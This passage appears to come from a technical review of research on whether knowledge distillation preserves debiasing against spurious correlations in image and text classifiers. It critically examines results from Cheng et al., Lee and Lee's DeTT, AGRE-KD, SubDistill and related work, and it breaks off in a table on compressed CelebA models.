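Comparing a distilled student with one trained alone can't show that the teacher's knowledge made the difference, because soft targets also regularise training by discouraging a student from putting all its probability on one label. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) therefore adds a control in which the "teacher" gives every class the same probability and the rest of the training stays the same. Across 22 experimental set-ups, this uninformative teacher frequently produced the largest improvements in accuracy and loss.

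Abbasi uses a different control, with two teachers of nearly equal accuracy, one a single network and the other an ensemble of five. If distillation transfers something specific, each student should resemble its own teacher more than the other one. Every student's scores correlated better with the ensemble's, including those of a student trained alone (0.749 against 0.707), so a direct comparison would have overstated distillation's effect. After subtracting this baseline difference, the shifts towards the students' own teachers were real but small, at 0.007 and 0.026. They appeared only at temperature 4, with no detectable shift at temperature 1, which gave the best accuracy.

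### The main study

Cheng and colleagues posted their full study in October 2025. It covers ordinary training (ERM) and eight debiasing methods, seven of which their appendix describes:

| Method | Data | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| HypothesisOnly-PoE | Text | Product of experts with a biased model that receives only the hypothesis |
| WeakLearner-PoE | Text | Product of experts with a two-layer BERT as the biased model |
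| AttentionPoE | Text | Product of experts applied to attention weights |
| KernelWhitening | Text | Reshapes sentence representations to separate robust features from spurious ones |
| σ-Damp | Images | Scales the loss by a temperature, on the theory that the usual loss favours shortcuts |
| DeepFeatReweight | Images | Retrains the last layer on balanced data |
| PerSampleGrad | Images | Samples training examples according to the size of their gradients in a biased model |

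The eighth is CurriculumDebiasing, which comes from work on fine-tuning only a small part of a model. The text models are BERT and T5, and the image models are ResNet and ViT, an image version of the transformer design behind BERT. Each comes in five sizes, which Cheng's group call Tiny, Small, Medium, Base and Large. BERT ranges from 2 to 24 layers, and ResNet from 18 to 152. They distil each teacher into students of its own size and every smaller size. The datasets are MNLI, QQP, CelebA and Waterbirds, and every experiment uses three seeds.

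The distilled students apparently train on both the debiasing objective and the teacher's outputs, since Cheng's group suggest that optimising the two together may trap students in poor solutions. A student can therefore be robust because of its own debiasing rather than anything it learned from the teacher. A developer who debiases only the teacher and then distils it in the ordinary way may get different results.

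The amount of training data is also unclear. The appendix gives 16,000 images for CelebA and 43,000 pairs for QQP, but CelebA's standard training set has 162,770 images, and *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) puts QQP at over 400,000 pairs. The figures may be misprints, or the group may have used about a tenth of the data. The difference could matter because the group reports that the effect of distillation depends on training set size.

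### How much of the loss comes from distillation

On average, the distilled students scored 5.1 points lower than their teachers in-distribution and 7.3 points lower out-of-distribution. Compared with students trained alone, they scored 1.4 points higher in-distribution and 0.7 points lower out-of-distribution. The paper's results table gives these differences without signs, but the directions reported here match the paper's text and the printed difference in spurious gap.

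These averages go into the equation as follows:

- Out-of-distribution, 7.3 = 6.6 + 0.7. Being smaller costs about 6.6 points, and distillation costs another 0.7.
- In-distribution, 5.1 = 6.5 − 1.4. Being smaller costs about 6.5 points, and distillation recovers 1.4.

The split is rough because the averages probably cover slightly different sets of models. Pairs of equal size seem to count only in the comparison between students. Even so, most of the lost robustness seems to come from the student's size. Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that distillation undermines debiasing overall, but this describes how the student compares with its teacher. A developer who needs a small model would not necessarily get a much more robust one by training it without a teacher.

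For images, though, training without a teacher may help. On text, out-of-distribution scores for students trained alone and distilled students differed by at most one point at every size. On images, students trained alone had worst-group accuracy up to 7.5 points higher. With a Base teacher, their lead ranged from 2.3 to 7.5 points, depending on the student's size.

Cheng's group found that teacher and student differed least when they were similar in size, and concluded that distillation transfers debiasing better between such models. Part of this pattern would appear without distillation, since a Tiny model differs more from a Large one than a Base model does. Comparing the distilled student with the student trained alone is a better test because it removes the effect of size. On images, this comparison supports their conclusion. When the teacher was the same size as the student, the student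 trained alone had a lead of −0.5 to 2.3 points over the distilled student, well below the 7.5 points seen with a larger teacher. The text results show little sign of such an effect.

They also report that Tiny students lose mainly robustness, while students of Large teachers lose mainly in-distribution accuracy. They infer this from the sign of the difference in spurious gaps, taking a positive value to mean lost robustness. But their table labels the differences "Teacher - Student", and in that order a positive value would mean that the teacher has the larger gap. It is therefore unclear whether the finding holds as stated or in reverse.

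A larger teacher did not reliably produce a more robust student. Among ordinary ERM models, which are not debiased, replacing a Medium teacher with a Base one raised a Tiny student's spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng's group suggest that a much larger teacher may exceed what a small student can learn.

Ordinary accuracy follows a similar pattern in larger language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the teacher's average performance and the student's was −0.01 on mathematics and 0.14 on following instructions. However, students did much worse when the teacher had no training on the task.

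Distillation doesn't always help in-distribution accuracy more than out-of-distribution performance. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in language model pretraining, where one teacher made the student 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data but 1.6% better on other text. The two results don't conflict, however, because "out-of-distribution" in that paper means text from different collections, not examples chosen because they contain a misleading cue.

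Cheng's group mainly tested distillation from outputs, which they list as a limitation. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) compares output distillation with methods that match the teacher layer by layer, using images with digits added as a misleading cue. The layer-wise methods were generally more robust to strong spurious correlations. One of them, SubDistill, stayed above 90% accuracy with the cue in half of the data, while others lost up to 20 points. Cheng's results may not apply to layer-wise distillation, and the choice of layer-wise method also seems to matter a lot.

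### Agreement with the teacher

Two models agree on an example if they predict the same label. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement with a Large teacher rose as the student grew, and was higher in-distribution than out-of-distribution. When the student was Tiny, agreement fell as the teacher grew and was higher out-of-distribution than in-distribution.

How closely two models agree doesn't show how accurate they are. Two models that both answer "entailment" whenever the words match will agree on almost all of HANS and get half of it wrong. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students often predict very differently from their teachers, even when they have enough capacity to match them exactly. When the two models are the same size, this mismatch can go with better accuracy.

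The student was sometimes right where the teacher was wrong, which Cheng's group take as a sign that students may acquire debiasing abilities their teachers lack. This is weak evidence because HANS and PAWS have only two labels, so whenever two models disagree, one of them must be right. A student that made random mistakes would correct some of its teacher's errors by chance. The 100 BERT models that McCoy's group trained also differed widely on HANS, although only their seeds were different. If distilled students had gained a new ability, they would have to score higher than students trained alone, but on text the two kinds of student scored about the same.

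It is more informative to measure agreement separately on the examples the teacher gets right and those it gets wrong. For each set, Mason-Williams and colleagues calculate

Δ = (agreement of distilled student with teacher) − (agreement of control with teacher),

where the control is either a model trained independently or one distilled from the uninformative teacher. Where they found a clear transfer from teacher to student, Δ was often larger on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers. Part of this may be a ceiling effect. A control that already agrees with 95% of the teacher's correct answers leaves distillation only five points to gain there, and much more room on the errors. They also didn't study debiased teachers. But if the pattern holds for them, a student would pick up whatever bias remains in the teacher more readily than it picks up the teacher's robustness.

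### Confidence, layers and circuits

Cheng and colleagues then looked for changes inside the models that might explain the losses.

They began with confidence, the probability a model gives to its prediction. Teachers were slightly more confident in-distribution and more moderate out-of-distribution. Students did not reproduce this difference, and their probabilities moved furthest from the teacher's on out-of-distribution data. Distilled students were also more confident than students trained alone, which Cheng's group link to worse out-of-distribution performance. But on text, the two kinds of student had nearly the same out-of-distribution scores, so the extra confidence can't have reduced accuracy much there. Abbasi also found that confidence can change without a change in accuracy. A teacher that relied on the planted feature made its student overconfident even though the student never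 saw that feature, but the student's F1 didn't change.

To compare layers, Cheng's group use centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same examples through both models and record the activations of one layer from each, as matrices X and Y with one row per example. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the two layers treat the same examples as similar to each other. The layers can have different widths, so the measure works for models of different sizes.

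The distilled student's early, middle and late layers resembled the teacher's corresponding layers on in-distribution data, but the resemblance was weaker in the middle and late layers on out-of-distribution data. This is consistent with the loss of robustness but doesn't establish its cause. Cheng's group compared the distilled student with both the teacher and the student trained alone, but didn't compare those two with each other. The student trained alone might differ from the teacher in the same layers.

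They also compare circuits, the sets of components inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. They estimate how much each attention head, and each of the MLP layers that process information between attention steps, raises or lowers the final logit:

| Model | Attention heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Moderately positive | Sometimes negative |
| Distilled student, compared with teacher | Negative | No consistent pattern |
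| Student trained alone | Negative in all layers | Strongly positive in the last one |
| Distilled student, compared with student alone | Suppressed | Emphasised |

The attention heads have a negative effect in both the distilled student and the student trained alone. The change of sign from the teacher therefore seems to come from the student's size or its separate training, although Cheng's group attribute it to distillation. Distillation may explain why the MLP layers play a greater role, and the heads a smaller one, in the distilled student than in the student trained alone. Cheng's group suggest that this is because distillation matches only the final logits and may miss what earlier layers contribute.

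### Whether different biases shift differently

The study gives less support to the claim that overall robustness can hold while particular biases change than the claim's place in the abstract suggests. For text, Cheng and colleagues base the claim largely on their finding that the difference between teacher and student varied much more with the student's size on the transfer sets, SNLI and MRPC, than on the out-of-distribution sets, HANS and PAWS. They infer that larger students may become more prone to some biases and more resilient to others.

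HANS and PAWS mostly test the same bias type, word overlap. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* reports that BERT scores about 91.3% on QQP but 32.2% on PAWS.

SNLI and MRPC don't isolate any bias type, and SNLI contains strong shortcuts of its own. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier given only the hypothesis. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label would score around 35%. They split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which this classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7%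 on the hard part.

A student that does better on SNLI may therefore be better at inference, or it may rely more on the wording of the hypothesis. In Cheng's study, performance on word-overlap tests changed differently from performance on a related dataset, but this doesn't show that robustness to one bias fell while robustness to another rose. Showing that would require scores for several cues, such as word overlap and negation, from the same pair of models. The image datasets test different cues, background and gender, but the charts average over them.

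The claim may still be true. The HateXplain student at temperature 9 had a smaller gender gap than its teacher but a much larger race gap, which is a clearer example than any average in Cheng's study. However, this example concerns fairness, and the teacher wasn't debiased.

The finding that distillation undermines debiasing overall is compatible with the claim that robustness "may remain stable." The claim describes what can happen to a particular student, while the 7.3-point loss is an average over many, so some students can stay level while most decline. The two statements can also refer to different comparisons, because distilled text students are clearly less robust than their teachers but about as robust as students trained alone.

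In an earlier abstract, from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Cheng and colleagues write that distillation transfers debiasing effectively when teacher and student are similar in size, and that the effect depends on the debiasing method, the models' relative sizes and the amount of training data. They make the same claim about stable overall robustness but don't mention that distillation undermines debiasing overall, or that debiased students gain nothing from a teacher. The introduction of the October paper still contains the more conditional findings, which are probably a better guide for a particular model than the general statement in the newer abstract.

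### Three remedies and an inconsistent table

Cheng and colleagues test three ways to preserve more of the teacher's performance:

- **More balanced data.** For text, they train both teacher and student on a generated dataset, filtered to weaken the links between cues and labels. For images, they use data with equally represented groups.
- **Stepwise distillation.** They distil the teacher into the next smaller size, then use that student as the teacher for the size below, and so on.
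- **Initialisation from the teacher.** The student starts with the teacher's weights, or with those of its first few layers if the teacher is larger. Their BERT sizes also differ in width, from 128 to 1,024 units, and they don't explain how they fit a wide layer into a narrow student.

The table shows how many points the student falls short of its teacher. Cheng's group report the first three columns, and the last is recalculated from the first two.

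| Training | In-distribution loss | Out-of-distribution loss | Difference in spurious gap, as printed | Difference in spurious gap, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| More balanced data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Stepwise distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Initialisation from the teacher | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

With standard distillation, the student loses 5.1 points in-distribution and 7.3 out-of-distribution. By the paper's own definition, its spurious gap is therefore 7.3 − 5.1 = 2.2 points larger than its teacher's, but the paper prints 12.7. The printed values are close to the sums of the two losses, which is 12.4 in this case. Adding the two figures would be correct only if the student had gained in-distribution accuracy while losing robustness, but Cheng's group state that teachers did better on both. The most likely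 explanation is a sign error, though even the sum doesn't quite match the printed value.

Cheng's group conclude from the printed column that the remedies narrow the gap by 4.5, 2.8 and 1.2 points, but in the recalculated column only initialisation narrows it, by 0.4 points compared with standard distillation. Stepwise distillation leaves the gap about the same, and more balanced data widens it by 0.9 points. Balanced data brings the student closer to its teacher on both in-distribution accuracy and robustness, but the gap widens because accuracy recovers more.

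The same table compares distilled students with students trained alone:

| Training | In-distribution difference | Out-of-distribution difference | Difference in spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| More balanced data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Stepwise distillation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Initialisation from the teacher | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Adding the columns is correct here, apart from rounding, because distilled students did better in-distribution and worse out-of-distribution than students trained without a teacher. But in the table, a smaller difference always counts as an improvement, even in-distribution, where it means that the distilled student has less of an advantage.

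The two sets of results are also inconsistent. Stepwise distillation changes neither the original teacher nor the student trained alone, so any improvement in the distilled student should appear in both comparisons. The distilled student gains 1.5 points in-distribution relative to the teacher (5.1 − 3.6), but its lead over the student trained alone shrinks from 1.4 to 1.0. Including pairs of equal size in one comparison could dilute the gain but not reverse it.

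The out-of-distribution losses are the most useful part of the table. The gap between student and teacher was smaller with every remedy, by 1.9 points with more balanced data, 1.4 with stepwise distillation and 0.8 with initialisation. Balanced data also changes the teacher's training, so that gap may have shrunk because the teacher got worse, not because the student got better. The table doesn't include the models' actual scores, which would help distinguish the two. It also has no error bars and averages over datasets and types of model. The remedies are worth trying, and balanced data is the most promising, but the table doesn't show whether any of them protects against a particular bias.

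## Distilling from a teacher that has been debiased

Unlike Cheng's group, a developer who has already debiased a large model may distil it on the original training data without debiasing the student. The teacher's predictions depend little on the spurious cue, but the student's training examples still contain it.

### Lee and Lee's controlled test

Lee and Lee (2023) distilled students from debiased teachers on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MNLI. They debiased the teachers with group DRO. The distillation needed group labels only in a small validation set for choosing settings. For images, the teacher was a ResNet-50 and the student was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. For text, they distilled BERT into DistilBERT. The student results are means over three seeds. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

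| Model | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 92.9 / 90.7 | 91.9 / 90.8 | 80.3 / 78.8 | 85.0 / 78.9 |
| Student alone, ERM | 95.9 / 44.1 | 75.0 / 33.8 | 50.7 / 14.1 | 91.0 / 57.5 |
| Student alone, group DRO | 93.0 / 86.4 | 87.0 / 81.1 | 50.7 / 47.5 | 82.2 / 77.3 |
| Distilled, α = 0.5 | 95.6 / 62.0 | 87.9 / 67.9 | 57.5 / 46.2 | 87.5 / 69.1 |
| Distilled, α = 1 | 93.7 / 84.4 | 88.6 / 84.9 | 57.3 / 51.0 | 85.0 / 74.0 |
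| SimKD | 93.0 / 89.0 | 82.1 / 71.4 | 70.7 / 64.1 | 87.0 / 74.0 |
| DeTT | 92.8 / 89.5 | 90.1 / 87.5 | 74.8 / 70.2 | 86.7 / 75.0 |

On CelebA, the student distilled with α = 0.5 had higher average accuracy than its teacher (95.6% against 92.9%), but its worst-group accuracy was 28.7 points lower.

The debiased teacher helped, since every distilled student beat the ERM student on the worst group. But on all four datasets, the distilled student with α = 0.5 did worse than a student of the same size trained directly with group DRO, by 24.4 points on CelebA and 1.3 on MNLI. The group DRO student had the advantage of group labels for the whole training set.

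### How the true labels can bring the cue back

At α = 1, which removes the true-label term, worst-group accuracy was 22.4 points higher on CelebA and 17.0 points higher on Waterbirds than at α = 0.5, while average accuracy on CelebA fell by 1.9 points. The gains of about five points on the two text datasets are less informative because the reported spread across seeds on CivilComments was 6.5 points at α = 0.5, and the MNLI students have a more basic problem, described below.

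The likely explanation is that the label term is just the ordinary training loss on biased data. The derivative of the whole distillation loss with respect to the student's logit for label k is

(1 − α) · (p^S_k − y_k) + (α / τ) · (p^S_k(τ) − p^T_k(τ)),

where y_k is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. The teacher's part vanishes once the student matches the teacher, even if the teacher gives the right label a probability of only 0.8. The label part keeps pushing until the student is certain. For photographs of men, an easy way to become more certain is to predict "non-blond" every time, which is right for 98% of the men in CelebA's training set.

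The labels and the teacher may not have equal weight at α = 0.5. Lee and Lee's written loss omits the usual τ² factor, which makes the teacher's contribution roughly 16 times weaker at τ = 4. If their code also omits it, the labels dominated training at α = 0.5, and a student trained with the factor might lose less robustness. They tested only two values of α, so it's unclear how much weight on the labels is safe.

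Removing the label term should help less if the teacher's outputs on the training data nearly match the labels. Lee and Lee also distilled a Waterbirds teacher debiased with Just Train Twice, which had fitted its training images perfectly. The teacher's worst-group accuracy was 86.0% and the student's at α = 1 was 73.6%, a loss of 12.4 points, compared with 5.9 when the teacher was trained with group DRO. With a similar teacher on CelebA, the student lost only 0.5 points, but that teacher's worst-group accuracy was much lower, at 77.2%.

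### Uneven losses within one student

SimKD is an existing method that copies the teacher's last layer into the student and trains the other layers to match the teacher's features. It uses no labels. Lee and Lee applied it to the Waterbirds images, and then distilled the same teacher using ImageNet photographs, most of which don't show birds. The accuracies by group were:

| Group | Teacher | Student, Waterbirds images | Student, ImageNet images |
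|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4 | 89.4 | 85.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 90.8 | 71.4 | 82.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 91.0 | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.7 | 92.1 | 91.1 |

These group names differ from the paper's, which labels the group that fell from 90.8% to 71.4% as waterbirds on land and the group that rose from 91.7% to 92.1% as landbirds on land. Lee and Lee seem to have swapped the two kinds of bird, as they did in their list of group sizes. Landbirds make up about 78% of the test images, so with the printed names this student's average would be 86.6%. With the corrected names it would be 82.2%, which matches the reported 82.1% apart from rounding.

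In this one student, accuracy on landbirds on water fell by 19.4 points, while accuracy on waterbirds on water rose slightly. A misleading background lowered the teacher's accuracy by 2.6 points on landbirds and 0.7 on waterbirds. It lowered the student's accuracy by 18.0 and 7.5 points, so the student relied on the background far more than its teacher.

The student distilled on ImageNet photographs was also worse at landbirds, but on both backgrounds. A misleading background lowered its accuracy by 2.9 and 0.7 points, almost the same as for the teacher. This is good evidence that the cue in the distillation data, more than compression, brought back the reliance on backgrounds. It also fits with balanced data being the most promising remedy that Cheng and colleagues tried. However, ImageNet is far larger than Waterbirds, so the amount of data may have contributed.

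The pattern on CelebA was the reverse. Accuracy on blond men fell from 90.7% to 89.0% when the student learned from CelebA's own images, and to 80.6% when it learned from ImageNet. Perhaps ImageNet has too few close-up faces to teach a student about hair. Data without the cue may help little if they don't activate the features the task needs.

The better method also depended on the dataset. Output distillation with α = 1 beat SimKD by 13.5 points on the worst group in Waterbirds, but SimKD was 4.6 points better on the worst group in CelebA. A developer who chose a method by its results on background bias, as in Waterbirds, might therefore choose the worse method for gender bias, as in CelebA.

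### Copying the last layer and upweighting mistakes

Lee and Lee's method, DeTT (debiasing by teacher transplanting), adds upweighting to SimKD. The idea of copying the teacher's last layer comes from Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that retraining that layer alone can debias a network.

1. Split each network into a feature extractor φ and a last layer g, so that the teacher computes g_T(φ_T(x)) for an input x.
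2. Copy g_T into the student and freeze it. If the student's features have a different width, insert a small trainable projector Π before the copied layer. DistilBERT has the same width as BERT and needs no projector.
3. Train a separate model with ERM for a limited time, as in Just Train Twice, and record which training examples it misclassifies. Give these a weight w(x) of λ and all others a weight of 1.
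4. Train φ_S and Π to minimise the average of w(x) · ‖Π(φ_S(x)) − φ_T(x)‖².

The labels serve only to find the mistakes in step 3. DeTT had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the students trained without group labels, and it beat the student trained with group DRO on every dataset except CivilComments. It still trailed its teacher by 1.2 points (on CelebA) to 8.6 points (on MNLI).

Most of the benefit on images seems to come from upweighting, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.4% to 87.5%. When Lee and Lee added upweighting to output distillation with α = 1, without the copied layer, the student reached 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. DeTT reached 87.5% and 89.5%, and chance could explain differences this small. Lee and Lee describe both upweighting and the copied layer as essential, but these results support that claim only for upweighting.

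The right weight, λ, varies with the dataset. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 76.6% with λ = 5, 84.7% with λ = 20 and 87.5% with λ = 50, the largest value tested. On CelebA, it stayed between 88.0% and 89.5% with or without upweighting. As with Just Train Twice, choosing λ requires validation examples with group labels, so a developer who doesn't know the cue can't tune it this way.

DeTT also requires training an extra model, and its projector adds layers that may not suit a device with tight limits. Its performance depends on the teacher. With the Just Train Twice teacher on Waterbirds, DeTT reached 77.0% worst-group accuracy, while a student trained with Just Train Twice and no teacher reached 80.5%. Lee and Lee attribute this gap to overfitted features.

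### The fall from 78.8% to 46.2% on MNLI

Lee and Lee's introduction highlights the fall in worst-group accuracy on MNLI, where the cue is negation, as evidence that distillation loses debiasing. But the student's average accuracy also fell, from 80.3% to 57.5%. DistilBERT normally reaches about 82%, according to Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. The student lost much more than its resistance to negation words, because it also gets many ordinary examples wrong.

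The 32.6-point fall is the sum of a 22.8-point fall in the average and a 9.8-point increase in the gap between the average and the worst group. This suggests that lost debiasing may account for less than a third of the fall, although the split doesn't separate the causes exactly.

Distillation probably didn't cause the collapse, because the DistilBERT students trained without a teacher did even worse on average, at 50.7% to 55.1%. The size of the training set can't explain it either, since Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT to 82.5% on the same version of MNLI. The two students with a copied last layer averaged 70.7% and 74.8%, so the cause may be how the other students learned their last layer.

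*Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) later showed that DistilBERT can keep its teacher's robustness to negation. The student reached 80.1% accuracy on average and 78.9% on the worst group, compared with the teacher's 81.4% and 77.7%. The method, DEDIER, attaches a small classifier to an early layer of the student and retrains it after every epoch. Early layers tend to pick up simple cues, so this classifier's confident mistakes often mark examples where those cues are misleading.

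When the early classifier gets an example wrong, DEDIER multiplies the distillation loss on that example by exp(b · m^a), where m is the difference between the classifier's two highest probabilities and a and b are hyperparameters. With b = 4, an example it gets wrong with near certainty counts about 55 times as much as one it gets right. The student trains only to match the teacher's outputs, as with α = 1.

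Tiwari and colleagues reprint Lee and Lee's results for the standard methods, so they don't independently check the 46.2% figure. They also report 78.9% and 77.9% for DeTT on MNLI, whereas Lee and Lee report 74.8% and 70.2%, even though both papers print the same spreads across seeds. At least one pair of figures must be wrong or out of date. CelebA and Waterbirds are therefore much better evidence than MNLI that ordinary distillation loses debiasing.

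### Distilling several debiased teachers

An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, can do better on the worst group than its members do alone. In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024) tested whether one small student can gain the same advantage. They trained teachers that differed only in their random seeds, debiased each by retraining its last layer on group-balanced data, and distilled ten at a time into a single student. They used the same network types as Lee and Lee and set α = 1 and τ = 4, with three seeds.

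| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teachers | 94.2 / 90.9 | 93.7 / 90.1 | 85.9 / 77.9 |
| Student debiased without a teacher | 91.4 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 88.9 | 85.7 / 76.5 |
| Distilled from the teachers' average | 90.8 / 82.9 | 92.4 / 83.4 | 90.8 / 75.0 |
| AGRE-KD | 91.3 / 87.9 | 91.7 / 91.9 | 90.2 / 75.9 |

Much of the debiasing carried over to the students, even though it had changed only the teachers' last layers. Students distilled from the average of teachers without debiasing reached only 46.4% accuracy on Waterbirds' worst group and 28.8% on CelebA's. But distilling from the average of ten debiased teachers still produced a less robust student than debiasing the small network directly. On CivilComments, average accuracy rose by 4.9 points while worst-group accuracy fell by 2.9.

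Averaging can go wrong because the direction of training that suits most teachers on most examples may not suit the rare groups. AGRE-KD, the method Kenfack and colleagues propose, therefore uses an extra model that was never debiased as a guide to what to avoid. For each training example, it computes the gradient that would move the student towards the biased model (∇ℓ_b) and the gradient that would move it towards each teacher t (∇ℓ_t). The teacher's weight is

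W_t = 1 − cos(∇ℓ_t, ∇ℓ_b),

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. A teacher with a cosine of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with a cosine of −0.5 gets 1.5, so the student mostly follows the teacher that differs more from the biased model. The method needs no class or group labels during distillation. When only one of five teachers was debiased, AGRE-KD still improved the worst group considerably, whereas the other methods tended to follow the biased majority.

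The 91.9% for AGRE-KD on CelebA can't be a worst-group accuracy, because the average in the same row is 91.7% and an average can't be lower than the lowest group's accuracy. A separate experiment with five teachers reports accuracy for every group. Worst-group accuracy was nearly the same for the teachers (90.1%) and the student (90.4%), but the worst group changed from blond men to non-blond women.

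The five-teacher experiment also shows where averaging does its damage on Waterbirds:

| Group | Teachers | Student, averaged teachers | Student, AGRE-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 95.5 | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 94.3 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 92.1 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.6 |

With averaged teachers, the student lost accuracy only on images with misleading backgrounds. AGRE-KD recovered nearly half of the loss for waterbirds on land but almost none for landbirds on water.

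Kenfack's group attributed the losses to the student's smaller capacity and repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 student, the same size as its teachers. With averaged teachers, this student's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.2%, only 0.7 points below the teachers, compared with an 8.0-point loss for the ResNet-18 student. But a ResNet-18 debiased without a teacher scored 86.7%, so by the equation in the previous section, the smaller size accounts for 4.2 of the 8.0 points and distillation for the other 3.8. On CelebA, size accounts for 1.2 points and distillation for 5.5. Part of the distillation loss may reflect the group-balanced data, because the student trained alone used those data directly, while the distilled student benefited from them only through its teachers.

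### When the teacher ignores the cue

*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* varies the cue in the distillation data while the teacher stays the same. The teachers are ordinary ImageNet models, and the students learn only to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. A handwritten digit in the corner of the image matches the kind of bird during training but is random during testing. The teachers weren't debiased, but they had never learned to use the digits, and the digits lowered their accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

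The table gives test accuracy with digits on none, half and all of the images. Guessing would score 20%.

| Teacher and student | Outputs only | Best of three other layer-wise methods | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 90.8 / 83.9 / 45.6 | 92.3 / 91.6 / 61.6 | 93.6 / 91.7 / 86.4 |
| WideResNet101 to MobileNetV4 | 90.0 / 62.7 / 32.0 | 91.3 / 75.1 / 30.7 | 96.8 / 92.7 / 66.9 |
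| ViT to EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9 / 72.7 / 24.0 | 95.7 / 76.8 / 28.5 | 96.4 / 92.1 / 58.3 |

The output-only loss has no label term, yet these students came to rely on the digits. When every training image has a matching digit, a student can reproduce the teacher's outputs by reading the digit, and its loss is as low as if it had recognised the bird. Setting α to 1 therefore can't protect a student if the cue also predicts the teacher's outputs.

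Matching the teacher's internal activations makes this shortcut harder for the student to use, because the teacher's layers represent the bird and not the digit. But the three older layer-wise methods did little better than output matching when all images had digits, except with the ResNet18 pair. SubDistill first finds the directions in each of the teacher's layers that matter most for the five birds, then aligns the student's activations with them. When the researchers swapped the digit or covered other parts of the image, the ResNet student trained only on the teacher's outputs reacted mainly to the digit, while the SubDistill student reacted mainly to the bird.

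The middle figures average over test images with and without digits. If the output-only MobileNet student still scored 90% on images without digits, its 62.7% average would imply about 35% on images with digits. The study also chose each method's settings using validation images with random digits. Developers who don't know the cue can't build such a validation set, so their results could be worse.

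A student can also resist a cue while training on the true labels. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a teacher on a clean fifth of the data and a student on the rest, to which they had added a cue. They kept the true-label term in the student's loss and added a term for each layer. A small classifier on each layer predicts the disease, and the student's classifiers learn to match the teacher's. The teacher and student are apparently the same size in the main experiments, so those experiments don't test compression.

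They measured the difference in how often a model detects the disease when the cue agrees with the label and when it conflicts with it. Zero means no difference. These are the results for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, with a cue that predicted the label perfectly in training:

| Planted cue | ERM | Distilled student | Trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 1.000 | 0.377 | 0.131 |
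| Square in a fixed place | 1.000 | 0.079 | 0.020 |
| Square in a random place | 0.991 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

The label term is therefore not enough to bring a cue back when the student must also match a clean teacher at every layer. The method protected against squares much better than against noise on the same task and type of network. Boland and colleagues suspect that noise destroys texture needed for the diagnosis, which would also explain why the model trained on clean data did worst on noise. On photographs of skin lesions, however, the distilled student's difference under noise was only 0.068, so a result for one cue may not carry over even to the same cue in another task.

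## Compression without a debiasing step

A debiased student may be less robust than its teacher partly because compression also makes models that were never debiased less robust. The effect of compression on those models is therefore the baseline for judging a debiased student. Research on this effect began around 2020 with small image networks and BERT, which are far behind current models. Work from 2025 and 2026 mainly covers language models that answer questions, and focuses more on social stereotypes than on dataset cues.

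### Rare groups and classes in image models

The best-known early claim is that compression keeps average accuracy high by performing worse on rare groups. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA and compared ordinary networks with pruned and quantised ones. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but it raised the false-positive rate (the share of non-blond people labelled blond) by a relative 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. They concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes".

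Relative changes can look dramatic when the starting value is tiny. Converting the published error rates into accuracies gives a different picture:

| Group | Share of training images | Uncompressed | 95% pruned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
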